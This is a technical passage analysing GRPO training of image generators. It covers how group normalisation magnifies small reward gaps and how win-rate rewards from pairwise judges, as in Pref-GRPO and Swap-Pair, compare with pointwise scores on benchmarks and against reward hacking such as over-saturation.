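| B | 0.3530 | +0.0036 | +1.384 |
| C | 0.3496 | +0.0002 | +0.068 |
| D | 0.3494 | 0.0000 | −0.010 |

The division multiplies every gap by about 387, so the gap of 0.0073 between the best and worst images becomes an advantage gap of 2.83. In the earlier made-up group with scores of 9, 6, 5 and 4, the 5-point gap between the best and worst images became an advantage gap of only 2.67.

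The 0.0073 gap between A and B may not be negligible. Multiplied by HPSv2's scaling constant of roughly 100, it becomes 0.73 points, which corresponds to a moderate preference, with people predicted to prefer B to A about 67% of the time. The predicted split between C and D is almost even, and their advantages are also nearly equal. The example demonstrates the magnification, but it doesn't show that the reward model was wrong about these images.

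Two invented groups of CLIPScores from Sun and colleagues show how group normalisation discards the size of reward differences. The wide group runs from 0.360 to 0.390, and the narrow one, from 0.366 to 0.369, has the same pattern at a tenth of the size. After normalisation, both get exactly the same advantages: −1.342, −0.447, 0.447 and 1.342. Sun and colleagues argue that the wide group is more likely to lead to real improvement, whereas the gaps in the narrow one may be random noise.

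They also describe the problem as a bias. In their analysis, the expected normalised advantage contains the true advantage multiplied by 1/(σ + ε), so prompts whose scores vary little count too much. If the scores for one prompt have a standard deviation of 0.01 and those for another 0.001, the same gain in score counts ten times as much for the second. Errors in estimating the standard deviation from a few images play only a small part. For normally distributed scores, Sun and colleagues calculate that the estimate is on average 3.5% too low with eight images and 1.7% too low with 16.

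This is a bias only if the goal is to raise the average raw score. A thousandth of a point may mean more on one prompt than on another, so giving each prompt the same weight can be reasonable. The stronger objection to the division is that small score gaps may be less reliable than large ones.

### When small gaps are mostly noise

A simple model separates the two parts of a score:

r = f + e, where f is the image's true quality and e is the reward model's error.

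Let s be the standard deviation of true quality among images of the same prompt, let t be the standard deviation of the errors, and suppose that the errors are independent of quality. The two variances add up, as before, so the correlation between score and quality is

s / √(s² + t²).

Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation does not change a correlation, so the advantage correlates with true quality as strongly as the reward does, apart from chance variation in small groups. The following example uses an invented error of t = 0.003 for both groups. To calculate the share of pairs in the right order, it also assumes that quality and errors are normally distributed.

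| | Large quality differences | Small quality differences |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of true quality, s | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| Spread of the scores | 0.0104 | 0.0032 |
| Correlation of advantage with quality | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| Share of the squared advantages due to error | 8% | 90% |
| Pairs of images in the right order | 91% | 60% |

Both groups have the same total squared advantage. Nearly all of it reflects quality in the first group, while the second group pushes the generator equally hard in a mostly random direction.

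*RAGEN-2* turns this into a lower bound on the noise in the update. Let ĝ be the update calculated from G samples after the division, and let g now be its average over many such groups. Then

E[|ĝ − g|²] ≥ (1/G) × (t² / V) × E[|ψ|²],

where V is the variance of the scores for the prompt. If the error stays the same, this minimum noise grows as 1/V. In the example, V is about 11 times smaller in the second group, so the minimum is about 11 times higher. It cannot keep growing without limit, however. V includes the variance of the errors, so t²/V is the same as t²/(s² + t²), which never exceeds 1. It is already 0.90 in the second group.

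The useful part of the update shrinks at the same time. Independent errors have no covariance with ψ, so only true quality contributes to g. The upper bound on g is proportional to the correlation in the table, which falls from 0.96 to 0.32.

The division scales signal and noise within a group by the same factor, so it does not worsen their ratio. It does harm by giving unreliable groups as much weight as reliable ones. In a batch with equal numbers of the two example groups, errors account for about 49% of the total squared advantage with the division and about 15% without it. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) dropped the division for language models with finely graded rewards because of this kind of amplification. Wang and colleagues kept it for images but replaced the scores with win rates.

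### Random errors and consistent biases

The noise in *RAGEN-2* is random, so the same output can get a different reward the next time. But HPSv2 gives the same image the same score every time, so its errors are fixed for each image. Treating them as noise is reasonable only if they follow no pattern that the generator can learn.

The distinction matters because random errors tend to cancel over many updates. *RAGEN-2* shows that when updates are pure noise, the expected squared distance from the starting weights grows in proportion to the number of updates, so the distance grows roughly as the square root of that number. After 400 updates of equal size, the weights have typically moved about 20 update lengths, compared with 400 if every update had pointed in the same direction. A consistent bias that made up only 5% of each update would also move the weights about 20 update lengths.

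Random noise therefore wastes training and can gradually damage the generator, but it doesn't explain why images drift towards one particular look. For them to become over-saturated, the reward model must consistently give more saturated images slightly higher scores. If a prompt's images differ little in true quality, this bias can determine which of them get positive advantages, and dividing by the standard deviation makes those advantages as large as if the images clearly differed in quality. The illusory advantage can therefore speed up reward hacking.

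Wang and colleagues observed that image quality began to collapse after about 160 training steps with HPSv2, earlier than with UnifiedReward. They link this to the smaller spread of HPSv2's scores. The comparison is weak evidence, because the two reward models use different scales and the division removes any difference in scale. The models also have different biases, which could explain the timing equally well.

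Scores with a narrow spread can still be reliable. Subtracting the mean removes any error that all images of a prompt share, and very similar images probably share much of their error. A narrow spread is also evidence that the remaining errors are small, because independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.003 would rarely produce a spread as small as 0.001. In the narrow group from Sun and colleagues, the differences in quality and the remaining errors may both be small, and the advantages could still be mostly right.

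Magnifying a small gap in reward is harmful only when the gap is unreliable. If an exact check of rendered text finds that one image has one more correct letter than another, the gap may be tiny, but it is real, and magnifying it helps the generator learn from a difference that would otherwise have little effect. An equally small gap in preference scores might reflect a real difference, random error or a bias towards bright colours, and researchers can't tell which from the standard deviation alone. They would have to compare the reward model's rankings with human choices between images generated from the same prompt, especially where the scores are close.

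## How does a win-rate reward work?

An image's win rate is the share of the other images in its group that it beats. Wang and colleagues brought this reward to image generation in *Pref-GRPO* to remedy the illusory advantage. They expect it to spread the rewards within a group more widely, make training less sensitive to small errors in the reward model, and match how people usually judge similar images, by comparing them. The reward does widen the spread, but group normalisation cancels most of the effect.

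### From comparisons to advantages

Pref-GRPO leaves most of GRPO as it is and changes how the images get their rewards:

1. The generator makes G images from one prompt. Wang and colleagues used groups of eight, all starting from the same noise.
2. A pairwise judge sees the prompt and two images from the group, and picks the better one. The program repeats this for every pair.
3. The program counts each image's wins and divides by the number of opponents: w_i = (wins of image i) / (G − 1).
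4. Group normalisation turns the win rates into advantages, and the rest of the update is the same as in ordinary GRPO.

The judge is UnifiedReward-Think, a version of UnifiedReward that writes out its reasoning before it chooses.

Suppose that in a group of four images, A beats the other three, B beats C and D, and C beats D. The win rates are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and the advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Any group of four has these same win rates and advantages if the judge's choices fit a single ranking without ties, and the ranking determines which image gets which values. Under the same condition, the advantages in a group of eight are always ±1.53, ±1.09, ±0.65 and ±0.22.

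### Judged pairs and sorted scores

A program can also compute win rates without a pairwise judge. It takes the pointwise scores and counts the higher score in each pair as the winner. Sorting the scores is enough for this, because an image in place k of the ranking has beaten the G − k images below it:

w = (G − k) / (G − 1).

Wang and colleagues trained one variant of their method this way, with scores from UnifiedReward. These win rates contain no information beyond the scores, and they omit the size of the gaps between scores.

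A pairwise judge can add information because it takes both images as input and may detect a difference that two separate scores miss. Wang and colleagues argue that it is easier to say which of two similar images is better than to give each one a well-calibrated score. Sorting scores doesn't have this advantage, since the reward model still rated each image alone.

The two kinds of win rate also respond differently to random errors. If a reward model scores one image too high, the same error affects all seven of that image's comparisons. A pairwise judge makes seven separate decisions, so some of its mistakes can cancel. For example, if it picks the wrong image at random in 10% of comparisons, an image whose win rate should be w gets 0.1 + 0.8w on average. This moves all win rates towards one half by the same proportion, so the order of the average win rates does not change. Averaging does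 not help if the judge consistently favours dark images, because it makes the same mistake in every comparison.

### Which image the judge sees first

A group of G images has G(G − 1)/2 pairs, so comparing each pair once takes 28 comparisons for eight images, 66 for 12 and 120 for 16. Wang and colleagues write that they compare every ordered pair, which would double these numbers, but they count 112 judge requests for four groups of eight, which matches one comparison per unordered pair.

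Comparing each pair only once can bias the win rates if the judge favours a position. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *One Worse Image Flips the Winner* that the released Pref-GRPO code always shows the image with the lower index first. When they used this procedure with Qwen3-VL-8B, a general vision-language model, as the judge, the image shown first won 62.5% of the comparisons. In a group of eight, image 1 is shown first in all seven of its comparisons, and image 8 in none. Their average win rates were 0.625 and 0.376, although an image's index is unrelated to its quality.

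A consistent ranking of eight images gives win rates with a standard deviation of 0.33, so a head start of 0.125 in win rate adds about 0.38 to an image's advantage. Because the index is unrelated to what the image shows, this adds noise to the update without pushing the generator towards a particular look. The effect may differ in size for Pref-GRPO's own judge, but all five judges that Chang and colleagues tested, including one from the UnifiedReward family, favoured the image shown first.

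To cancel the bonus the judge gives the first image, the Swap-Pair method asks about each pair in both orders and adds the judge's log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of the two answers' probabilities). Suppose the judge's real preference for image x over image y contributes m to the log-odds for x, and coming first contributes b. The log-odds for x are then m + b when x comes first and m − b when it comes second, so the sum is 2m. With m = 0.3 and b = 0.5, the judge picks x when x comes first (0.8) and y when y comes first (−0.2), but the sum of 0.6 correctly favours x. The bonus cancels exactly only if it is the same in both orders.

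Swap-Pair then gives each image one point per win and half a point per tie. An image's total is its ordinary win rate multiplied by G − 1, so both give the same advantages after group normalisation. Judging each pair twice raises the number of judge requests for eight images from 28 to 56.

### Ties and cheaper tournaments

The formula in *Pref-GRPO* counts only outright wins, so a tie would add nothing to either image's win rate. The released code counts a tie as half a win for each image. This difference can change the advantages even after normalisation. Suppose A beats C, but A ties with B and B ties with C. With half wins, the win rates are 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, and B's advantage is zero. If ties count for nothing, the win rates are 0.5, 0 and 0, and B gets the same negative advantage as C even though it never lost.

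Some ties come from how the program counts the answers. An older method, pairwise ranking prompting, also prompts the judge with the images in both orders but counts each answer as one vote, so it records a tie whenever the two answers disagree. With Qwen3-VL-8B as the judge, Chang and colleagues found such ties in 45% of pairs among the three images people ranked highest for a prompt. Adding the two answers' log-odds instead breaks nearly all these ties, but an image that wins by a tiny margin then gets as much credit as one that wins by a large margin.

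Comparing every pair takes much more computation as groups grow. *IRPM* (2026), a paper on reward models for language, estimates that a group of G samples needs on the order of G² comparisons for all pairs, roughly G log G for a knockout method, and G if every sample is compared with the same reference sample. In *Tournament-GRPO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used repeated knockouts to train a language model to write research reports. In the simplest version, the program shuffles eight answers and pairs them off, and each winner gets a point and advances. One knockout takes seven comparisons and hands out 3, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0 points. The second-best answer gets nothing if it meets the best one in the first round, so the program repeats the knockout with new draws and adds up the points.

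After one pass through the training data, the trained model scored 42.4 on a benchmark of research reports with one knockout, 52.3 with three and 46.3 with four. Comparing all pairs also gave 46.3. More comparisons should make the ranking more accurate, so this uneven pattern suggests much of the difference is due to chance.

A judge could also evaluate all eight images in a single request, but Chang and colleagues found that the result then depends heavily on how the images are presented. Reordering them changed the top choice in 62.5% of 128 groups, and in 89% of the groups at least one image's advantage changed sign. The result also depended on which other images were present, even when the judge rated the added image clearly worse. Comparing only two images at a time avoids this influence from other images.

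### Does the larger variance help?

Wang and colleagues attribute part of Pref-GRPO's benefit to the larger variance of win rates, which they expect to suppress the amplification behind the illusory advantage. They do not convert their own example of four HPSv2 scores into win rates, but the calculation is short:

| Image | HPSv2 score | Advantage from score | Win rate | Advantage from win rate |
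|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3457 | −1.44 | 0 | −1.34 |
| B | 0.3530 | +1.38 | 1 | +1.34 |
| C | 0.3496 | +0.07 | 2/3 | +0.45 |
| D | 0.3494 | −0.01 | 1/3 | −0.45 |

The standard deviation rises 144-fold, from about 0.0026 to 0.373. Dividing by it therefore multiplies each distance from the mean by only 2.7, instead of 387. But the distances have grown by a similar factor, so the advantages of the best and worst images barely change.

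The conversion to win rates mainly affects the middle two images, C and D. Their scores differ by 0.0002, which corresponds to a predicted preference of about 50.5% to 49.5%. The gap between their advantages grows from 0.08 with scores to 0.89 with win rates, and their share of the group's total squared advantage rises from about 0.1% to 10%. If an illusory advantage is a large advantage that comes from a negligible score gap, the conversion has created one. A pairwise judge might have a sounder reason to prefer C or D, but the improvement would then come from the judge and not from the larger variance.

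Converting evenly spaced scores to win rates doesn't change their advantages. For example, both groups of hypothetical CLIPScores from Sun and colleagues have the same advantages before and after the conversion.

A larger variance also doesn't mean that the rewards contain more information. If a reward model gave eight images random scores, sorting them would produce win rates with a standard deviation of 0.33, the same as with a perfect reward model. A pairwise judge that chose each winner at random would typically produce a standard deviation of about 0.19, which group normalisation would scale up to 1.

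Win rates do limit the influence of outliers. In a group of eight, a single badly broken image can get an advantage close to −2.65 from scores but only −1.53 from win rates. The other seven, which scores would leave almost level at +0.38, then range from −1.09 to +1.53. For a consistent ranking without ties, the largest possible advantage is

√(3(G − 1) / (G + 1)),

which is 1.53 for eight images and stays below 1.73 however large the group is. An image that gets an absurdly high score through a flaw in the reward model is therefore reinforced no more than any other winner. The price is that an image which is far better than the rest also counts no more than one that is barely better.

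This limit can fail with a pairwise judge. If one image beats all seven others, and the judge's preferences among those seven are circular so that each wins three times, the winner's advantage is again 2.65. If 27 of the 28 comparisons are ties, the winner of the remaining comparison gets an advantage of +2 and the loser gets −2.

Without ties or circles, the win rates in every group of eight have the same standard deviation, so dividing by it just multiplies all advantages by about 3. Win rates are already a form of group normalisation, because multiplying all the scores in a group by the same positive number doesn't change their ranking. A group whose images differ clearly gets the same weight as one whose images are nearly identical, and choosing prompts by reward variance would no longer separate the two.

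The larger variance enlarges the update only if the program does not divide by the standard deviation. In the HPSv2 example, the largest distance from the mean would grow from 0.0037 to 0.5. Multiplying the scores by a constant or raising the learning rate could enlarge the update by a similar amount. If the program does divide by the standard deviation, any benefit of win rates has to come from changes in the relative sizes of the advantages or from a better judge.

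### What the update maximises

When win rates are computed by sorting scores, an image's expected win rate is its percentile among the images that the generator currently makes for that prompt. An image that scores higher than 90% of them has an expected win rate of 0.9. If the generator improves until only 20% of its images score lower, the same image's expected win rate falls to 0.2.

In ordinary GRPO, an image's advantage can also go from positive to negative as the group's mean reward rises, but the difference between two images' rewards stays the same throughout training. With win rates, the expected difference is the share of the generator's current images that score between the two. The same gap in score therefore produces a larger difference in reward in score ranges where the generator's images are concentrated.

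The target therefore changes as the generator improves. Each update raises the probability of beating a frozen copy of the current generator, and a slightly better copy then replaces the frozen one. When win rates come from sorted scores, however, the images keep the same ranking. Win rates change how strongly training reinforces each image, but they still favour whichever image the reward model scores highest.

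*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* analyses rewards like this, where one sample's reward depends on the rest of its group. For an image x, let own(x) be the reward it can expect for itself, and let ext(x) be the total reward that the other images can expect when x is in their group. Without the division by the standard deviation, the average GRPO update makes images more probable according to

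own(x) − ext(x) / (G − 1).

Each image's score is its own reward minus the average reward of the other images in its group. These scores sum to zero over the group, so one image's score can rise only if the others' scores fall in total. The paper focuses mainly on diversity rewards, where this is harmful because an image that makes its group more varied also raises the other images' rewards.

Win rates are a special case because the total never changes. With half wins for ties, the win rates of a group always add up to G/2, so ext(x) = G/2 − own(x). Inserting this gives

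own(x) × G / (G − 1), minus a constant that has no effect on the update.

GRPO thus trains the generator to raise each image's chance of beating the others, which is the goal of Pref-GRPO. The factor G/(G − 1) arises because an ordinary reward is part of the group mean that GRPO subtracts, so the subtraction removes 1/G of it. Win rates don't change the group mean, so the subtraction doesn't shrink them in this way. The paper calls the factor harmless when win rates are the only reward, because it changes only the size of the step. If the program adds another reward, such as a CLIP score, to the win rates, the factor increases the win rates' relative weight by about 14% in a group of eight.

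The paper also proposes a correction, Team-GRPO, which credits each sample with the change it causes in the group's average reward. This helps with diversity rewards but would not work with win rates, where the training signal comes entirely from competition within the group. The average win rate is one half with or without any given image, so every advantage would be zero and the generator would learn nothing.

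Pref-GRPO divides by the standard deviation. If the judge's choices fit a ranking without ties, the divisor is the same for every group and the analysis still holds. Ties and circular preferences make the divisor vary between groups, which gives more weight to groups where the judge was less decisive.

### A reward curve that stays flat

The group's mean win rate is always one half if ties count as half wins. Each of the G(G − 1)/2 comparisons adds one win to the group's total, and dividing that total by G − 1 and then by G gives 1/2. The mean reward curve is therefore flat whether the generator's images are getting better or worse. If ties count for nothing, the mean falls below one half as they become more common, but this shows only that the judge is undecided more often.

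The usual warning sign of reward hacking, a rising reward alongside worsening images, is therefore missing. Yang and colleagues point out that the rewards from their knockouts also cannot show whether training has converged, because the answers being compared keep changing. They used the reward curve only to check that the program was computing rewards normally, and judged progress by a separate benchmark.

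Training with win rates needs such an outside measure, and one option is the win rate against a fixed opponent. Chang and colleagues generated one image with the trained model and another with the original model from the same noise, then counted how often HPSv2.1 scored the trained model's image higher. This win rate can rise because the original model does not change. It still depends on how HPSv2.1 scores images, and a generator could raise it by learning to score well on a similar reward model.

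### Preferences that run in circles

Pairwise comparisons can form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, which cannot happen when images are ranked by individual scores. If these three images are the whole group, each wins one of its two comparisons, so all three have a win rate of one half and an advantage of zero.

Chang and colleagues give a real example with four images of one prompt from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, judged by Qwen3-VL-8B. The first three, A, B and C, form a circle, and the fourth, D, beats A but loses to B and C. A and D have win rates of 1/3, while B and C have 2/3, so the advantages are −1 for A and D and +1 for B and C. Adding D lowers A's advantage from 0 to −1, although A and the judgments among A, B and C are unchanged. When selecting a single best image, Swap-Pair first removes any image that loses to another image that also beats everything it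 beats. Here it removes D, because C beats both D and A, the only image D beats. The training reward omits this step because every image in the group needs a reward.

The effect on a whole training run depends on whether there is an image that beats all the others. The tournament paper splits a pairwise reward into a part that is the same for both images and a part that one gains and the other loses. For win rates, this means writing

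P(x beats y) = 1/2 + a(x, y), where a(y, x) = −a(x, y).

The 1/2 is the same for every pair, so only a(x, y) gives the generator a training signal. The paper proves that an update based on a(x, y) is in general not the gradient of any fixed objective. This holds even when three or more images are ranked consistently, because the target changes during training. But a consistent ranking has a best image, so training can settle on that image.

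Training on win rate may not lead to lasting improvement if the judge's preferences are circular. For example, a judge might prefer photographs to paintings, paintings to cartoons, and cartoons to photographs. While the generator makes mostly photographs, its few cartoons win most of their comparisons, so training makes cartoons more common. Once cartoons dominate, paintings start to win, and once paintings dominate, photographs do. The generator can end up where it began, even though each update improves its chance of beating the version before it.

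No experiment has shown an image generator cycling in this way, and a circle among four images is weak evidence that one would. Circles also arise by chance when a judge's choices are partly random. If the judge picked the winner of every pair at random in a group of eight, 14 of the 56 possible sets of three images would form a circle on average. These circles differ from group to group, so their effects largely cancel over many updates. A generator would keep cycling only if the judge's preferences formed the same circle between whole kinds of images, consistently across many groups.

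## Do win-rate rewards produce better images?

Pref-GRPO beat pointwise rewards on every benchmark and quality measure in the experiments that introduced it. Most of its lead came with a new judge that compares two images directly. Converting the old pointwise scores into win rates improved the results only slightly, although it reportedly removed most of the drift towards dark images. In later experiments with repeated training runs, direct comparisons again worked better than separate ratings by the same judge. However, the released version of Pref-GRPO had no clear lead over pointwise UnifiedReward scores.

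### The Pref-GRPO results

Wang and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev, the openly available version of FLUX, on 5,000 prompts with eight images per prompt. For comparison, they trained the same generator with Flow-GRPO on three pointwise rewards: HPSv2, the sum of the HPSv2 and CLIP scores, and UnifiedReward. All versions were trained on the same prompts and tested from the same starting noise.

Their main test is UniGenBench, which they built. It has 600 prompts, each with one to five specific requirements, such as text that must appear in the picture or a relation between two objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a multimodal model from Google, checks four images per prompt against these requirements, and the score is roughly the percentage of requirements met. As a further check, they use GenEval and T2I-CompBench, which also test whether images match their prompts but have prompts from elsewhere. The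 last three columns of the table are quality scores that none of the training runs optimised.

| Training reward | UniGenBench | GenEval | T2I-CompBench | PickScore | ImageReward | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original FLUX) | 61.30 | 62.92 | 48.17 | 22.42 | 1.27 | 6.13 |
| HPSv2 | 58.77 | 59.31 | 46.77 | 22.62 | 1.34 | 6.20 |
| HPSv2 + CLIP | 61.81 | 64.85 | 49.18 | 22.61 | 1.30 | 6.25 |
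| UnifiedReward | 63.62 | 67.28 | 50.20 | 22.88 | 1.38 | 6.31 |
| Pref-GRPO | 69.46 | 70.53 | 51.85 | 23.02 | 1.44 | 6.52 |

Pref-GRPO scores 5.84 points higher than UnifiedReward on UniGenBench, 3.25 higher on GenEval and 1.65 higher on T2I-CompBench. On UniGenBench, the lead is largest for rendering text (47.13 against 34.44) and for prompts that require logical reasoning (44.09 against 32.05). The lead is less than one point for grammar, which covers things like negation and pronouns.

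The differences in quality scores are smaller than they may look. PickScore is a Bradley-Terry score, so a gap of 0.14 between two images of the same prompt predicts that people would choose the higher-scoring one 53.5% of the time. The gap of 0.60 between Pref-GRPO and the original FLUX corresponds to about 65%.

The generator trained on HPSv2 produced over-saturated images, and its UniGenBench score for style fell from 83.90 to 75.20. Yet it scored higher than the original FLUX on three quality scores, PickScore, ImageReward and the aesthetic score. Reward models trained on human preferences may share some biases, so an improvement on three of them does not rule out reward hacking.

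### How reliable is the lead?

Wang and colleagues report one result for each reward, with no repeated training runs or error bars. They list the original FLUX twice, with overall UniGenBench scores of 61.30 and 60.97 and category scores that differ by up to 1.4 points, which gives a rough idea of the measurement error. Pref-GRPO's overall lead is far larger than these differences, but its lead in grammar is not. The differences between the two sets of FLUX scores also don't include variation between training runs, which can be much larger.

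The training and test prompts do not overlap, but the same pipeline produced both, and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the prompts and judged the images. UniGenBench therefore tests the generators on the kind of prompt they were trained on. This alone cannot explain Pref-GRPO's lead, because the other versions were trained on the same prompts. But it may make the lead larger than it would be on other kinds of prompt, so the results on GenEval and T2I-CompBench are important.

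Wang and colleagues checked Gemini's judgements by asking five people to assess 400 cases. Gemini's judgements matched the majority's in 83% of them, while agreement among the people was 92%. Such errors matter little if they affect all generators equally, but would matter more if Gemini tended to favour images with a certain look in unclear cases.

### Dark and over-saturated images

The over-saturation with HPSv2 appeared abruptly around step 160, while the darkening with UnifiedReward was gradual. Adding the CLIP score to HPSv2 reduced but did not eliminate the over-saturation. Wang and colleagues found neither problem with Pref-GRPO, whose images kept the look of the original FLUX even after prolonged training.

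The evidence consists of reward curves and sample images. It includes no measurements of brightness or saturation, and no human comparisons of images from the different generators. The sample images are clear enough to show that the drift happened with the pointwise rewards. They are weaker evidence that it was absent with Pref-GRPO, because a slight darkening would be hard to notice in a handful of pictures.

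### The same scores turned into win rates

Pref-GRPO replaces UnifiedReward's scores with win rates from a different judge. To separate the effects of these two changes, Wang and colleagues also trained a version of FLUX on win rates computed from UnifiedReward's own scores.

| Training reward | UniGenBench | GenEval | UnifiedReward | PickScore | ImageReward | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
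| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 | 3.14 | 22.88 | 1.38 | 6.31 |
| Win rates from the same scores | 64.32 | 68.13 | 3.20 | 22.91 | 1.39 | 6.35 |
| Pref-GRPO (pairwise judge) | 69.46 | 70.53 | 3.26 | 23.02 | 1.44 | 6.52 |
| Share of the gain from the conversion | 12% | 26% | 50% | 21% | 17% | 19% |

The conversion raised UniGenBench by 0.70 points, and the pairwise judge added 5.14 more. The judge also accounts for about three quarters of the gain or more on most of the other measures. All six numbers rose after the conversion, but they come from a single pair of training runs, so they are not six independent confirmations. The 0.70 gain is also only about twice the difference between the two UniGenBench scores for the original FLUX.

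Wang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the switch to relative comparisons is the key stabilising factor and that the pairwise judge strengthens it further. Their evidence is that the dark drift in the images largely disappeared when they used win rates computed from UnifiedReward's own scores, even though the reward model was the same. If that result holds up, it supports their conclusion about stability, but not the idea that win rates as such are the main reason for the higher benchmark scores.

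The result is surprising because win rates computed from scores still favour the image the reward model scores highest. Wang and colleagues reject the simpler remedy of shrinking or clipping the advantages because the updates would be weaker and the generator would still tend to follow unreliable score differences. The same objection applies to these win rates, which limit the influence of outliers but do not correct a bias in the reward model.

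In the table, the version trained on win rates reached a UnifiedReward score of 3.20 on the test prompts, compared with 3.14 for the version trained directly on the scores. This suggests that the difference in drift did not arise because the win-rate version had made less progress towards a high score. Repeating both runs a few times and plotting the average brightness of the images would show whether the difference is real. Training a third version on clipped scores would show whether the difference comes from limiting outliers.

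Even without an explanation, the conversion is easy to try because it needs no additional judge. Wang and colleagues recommend it to anyone who has only pointwise scores. On their evidence, it is reasonable to try, but the expected gain in benchmark scores is small.

The larger gain from the pairwise judge is also hard to interpret. UnifiedReward-Think receives both images at once, but it also writes out its reasoning before deciding and had additional training, and any of these differences could explain the improvement. A fairer comparison would use the same judge throughout and change only whether it receives one image or two.

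### Wrong votes and an added reward

Wang and colleagues also tested how errors in the reward affect Pref-GRPO by reversing the outcome of each comparison with a probability of 10%. UniGenBench fell from 69.46 to 67.92 and GenEval from 70.53 to 70.12, but both stayed well above the results with UnifiedReward scores. PickScore fell from 23.02 to 22.90, which removed most of Pref-GRPO's small lead.

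This kind of error is relatively harmless because random mistakes, unlike a consistent bias, don't change the average order of the win rates. The noise was also modest. Wang and colleagues chose a 10% reversal rate to roughly match how often people disagree about images, but in the data behind HPSv2, two annotators disagreed about 22% of the time. The total error rate was higher than 10%, however, because the judge also made mistakes of its own.

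The other experiment added a CLIP score to the win rates. UniGenBench rose slightly, from 69.46 to 70.02, and GenEval rose from 70.53 to 71.26. All the quality scores fell a little; PickScore, for example, went from 23.02 to 22.86. The images showed no obvious reward hacking. A pointwise score can therefore complement win rates, at least when it measures something different, such as how well the image matches the text.

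### Sixteen runs instead of one

Chang and colleagues provide an independent test with many more training runs. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for 200 steps with 64 images per step, changing only the reward between runs. Their main measure is the HPSv2.1 win rate over the original model on 1,200 prompts. A generator that has learned nothing useful would score 50% or less, and training on random rewards gave 42%.

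The researchers compared several ways of using the same judge, Qwen3-VL-8B. In one set of runs, the judge rated each image on its own from 1 to 10, and the program ranked the eight ratings. In another, the judge compared each pair once, as in the released Pref-GRPO code. A third set used Swap-Pair. The researchers also tested the released Pref-GRPO reward, with its own judge, and pointwise scores from UnifiedReward.

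| Reward | Runs | HPSv2.1 win rate (standard deviation between runs) | ImageReward win rate | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, ranked single ratings | 16 | 56.2% (6.0) | 55.9% | 68.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, pairs in one order | 16 | 62.6% (5.0) | 59.8% | 68.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, Swap-Pair | 16 | 66.4% (5.0) | 61.9% | 69.1 |
| UnifiedReward, pointwise scores | 8 | 57.4% (5.8) | 58.7% | 68.7 |
| Pref-GRPO as released | 8 | 58.5% (5.6) | 59.6% | 68.5 |
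| Pref-GRPO's judge, Swap-Pair | 8 | 60.7% (5.1) | 60.4% | 68.4 |

The top two rows show a comparison missing from the Pref-GRPO experiments. Both rewards use the same judge, without written reasoning, and both depend only on the ranking of the images within the group. The only important difference is whether the judge is given one image or two at a time. Using two raised the HPSv2.1 win rate by 6.4 points (95% interval roughly 2 to 10, based on the spread between runs), so direct comparison itself seems to help.

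Chang and colleagues also checked how often Qwen3-VL-8B ordered pairs of images the same way people did. When the model's separate ratings of the two images differed by less than half a point, Swap-Pair ordered 4.8 percentage points more pairs correctly than the ratings did. When the ratings differed by at least two points, the two methods were equally good. A pairwise judge is therefore most useful for images with nearly equal scores, which is the situation Wang and colleagues had in mind.

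The results for Pref-GRPO itself are less encouraging. Its HPSv2.1 win rate was only 1.1 points higher than with pointwise UnifiedReward scores, and the uncertainty is about six points in either direction, given eight runs each and the spread in the table. Pref-GRPO was also slightly ahead on ImageReward and slightly behind on GenEval. These runs used a different generator, much less computation and shorter training than those of Wang and colleagues. They therefore neither confirm nor refute the large lead reported there, though they do show that it does not appear automatically.

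### What Swap-Pair adds

With Qwen3-VL-8B as the judge, Swap-Pair beat single ratings by 10.2 points, with a 95% interval of 6.2 to 14.2. Its lead over judging pairs in only one order was smaller, at 3.4 points with an interval of 0.5 to 6.4, after Chang and colleagues added eight more runs of each. Asking about each pair in both orders and counting votes raised the win rate by only 0.6 points. Most of the improvement came from adding up the log-odds instead of counting votes, perhaps because this breaks the many ties that votes leave. Swap-Pair's lead over vote counting was still uncertain after 24 runs of each, at 2.6 points with an interval of −0.4 to 5.6.

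With Pref-GRPO's own judge, Swap-Pair was 2.2 points ahead of the released reward, but the interval ran from −3.5 to 7.9.

Swap-Pair with Qwen3-VL-8B also had a higher HPSv2.1 win rate than the released Pref-GRPO reward in two other settings. On FLUX, with six runs each, it scored 62.7% compared with 55.9%, and the interval for the difference was 0.4 to 13.1 points. In longer training of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, with 1,152 images per step, it scored 79.1% compared with 73.9%, but with only three runs each, the interval included zero. The two rewards use different judges, so these differences do not show how much asking in both orders contributes.

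Chang and colleagues also had five people compare images for 300 prompts, counting ties as half a vote. The raters preferred Swap-Pair's images to the original model's in 62.0% of judgements, to Pref-GRPO's in 56.8%, and to those of a generator trained directly on HPSv2.1 in 58.1%. That last generator had an HPSv2.1 win rate of 83.6%, compared with 66.4% for Swap-Pair, so the raters' preference was the reverse of the HPSv2.1 ranking. The raters did not compare Swap-Pair with a model trained on single ratings by the same judge.

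To look for reward hacking, the researchers continued some of the runs to 600 steps. Average colour saturation stayed within 2% of the original model's, and with Swap-Pair the variety among images of the same prompt was 94% of the original. The judge could compare images in all of these longer runs, so the runs do not show whether pointwise scores would have led to more drift. Neither the saturation measure nor the variety measure would reveal a drift towards dark images.

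### What the comparisons cost

In the Pref-GRPO experiments with eight images per prompt, computing the rewards for one training step took 7 seconds with the pairwise judge and 3 seconds with pointwise scores. With 16 images per prompt, the times were 22 and 5 seconds. Wang and colleagues used four extra GPUs to answer many requests in parallel, so the time grew more slowly than the number of comparisons.

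Judging each pair in both orders makes Swap-Pair slower still. On one GPU, a training step took 81.2 seconds, compared with 61.5 seconds when the judge evaluated each pair once. Chang and colleagues estimated that Swap-Pair's lead over the single-order method would shrink to 2.1 points if both had the same computing time.

### The case for pointwise rewards

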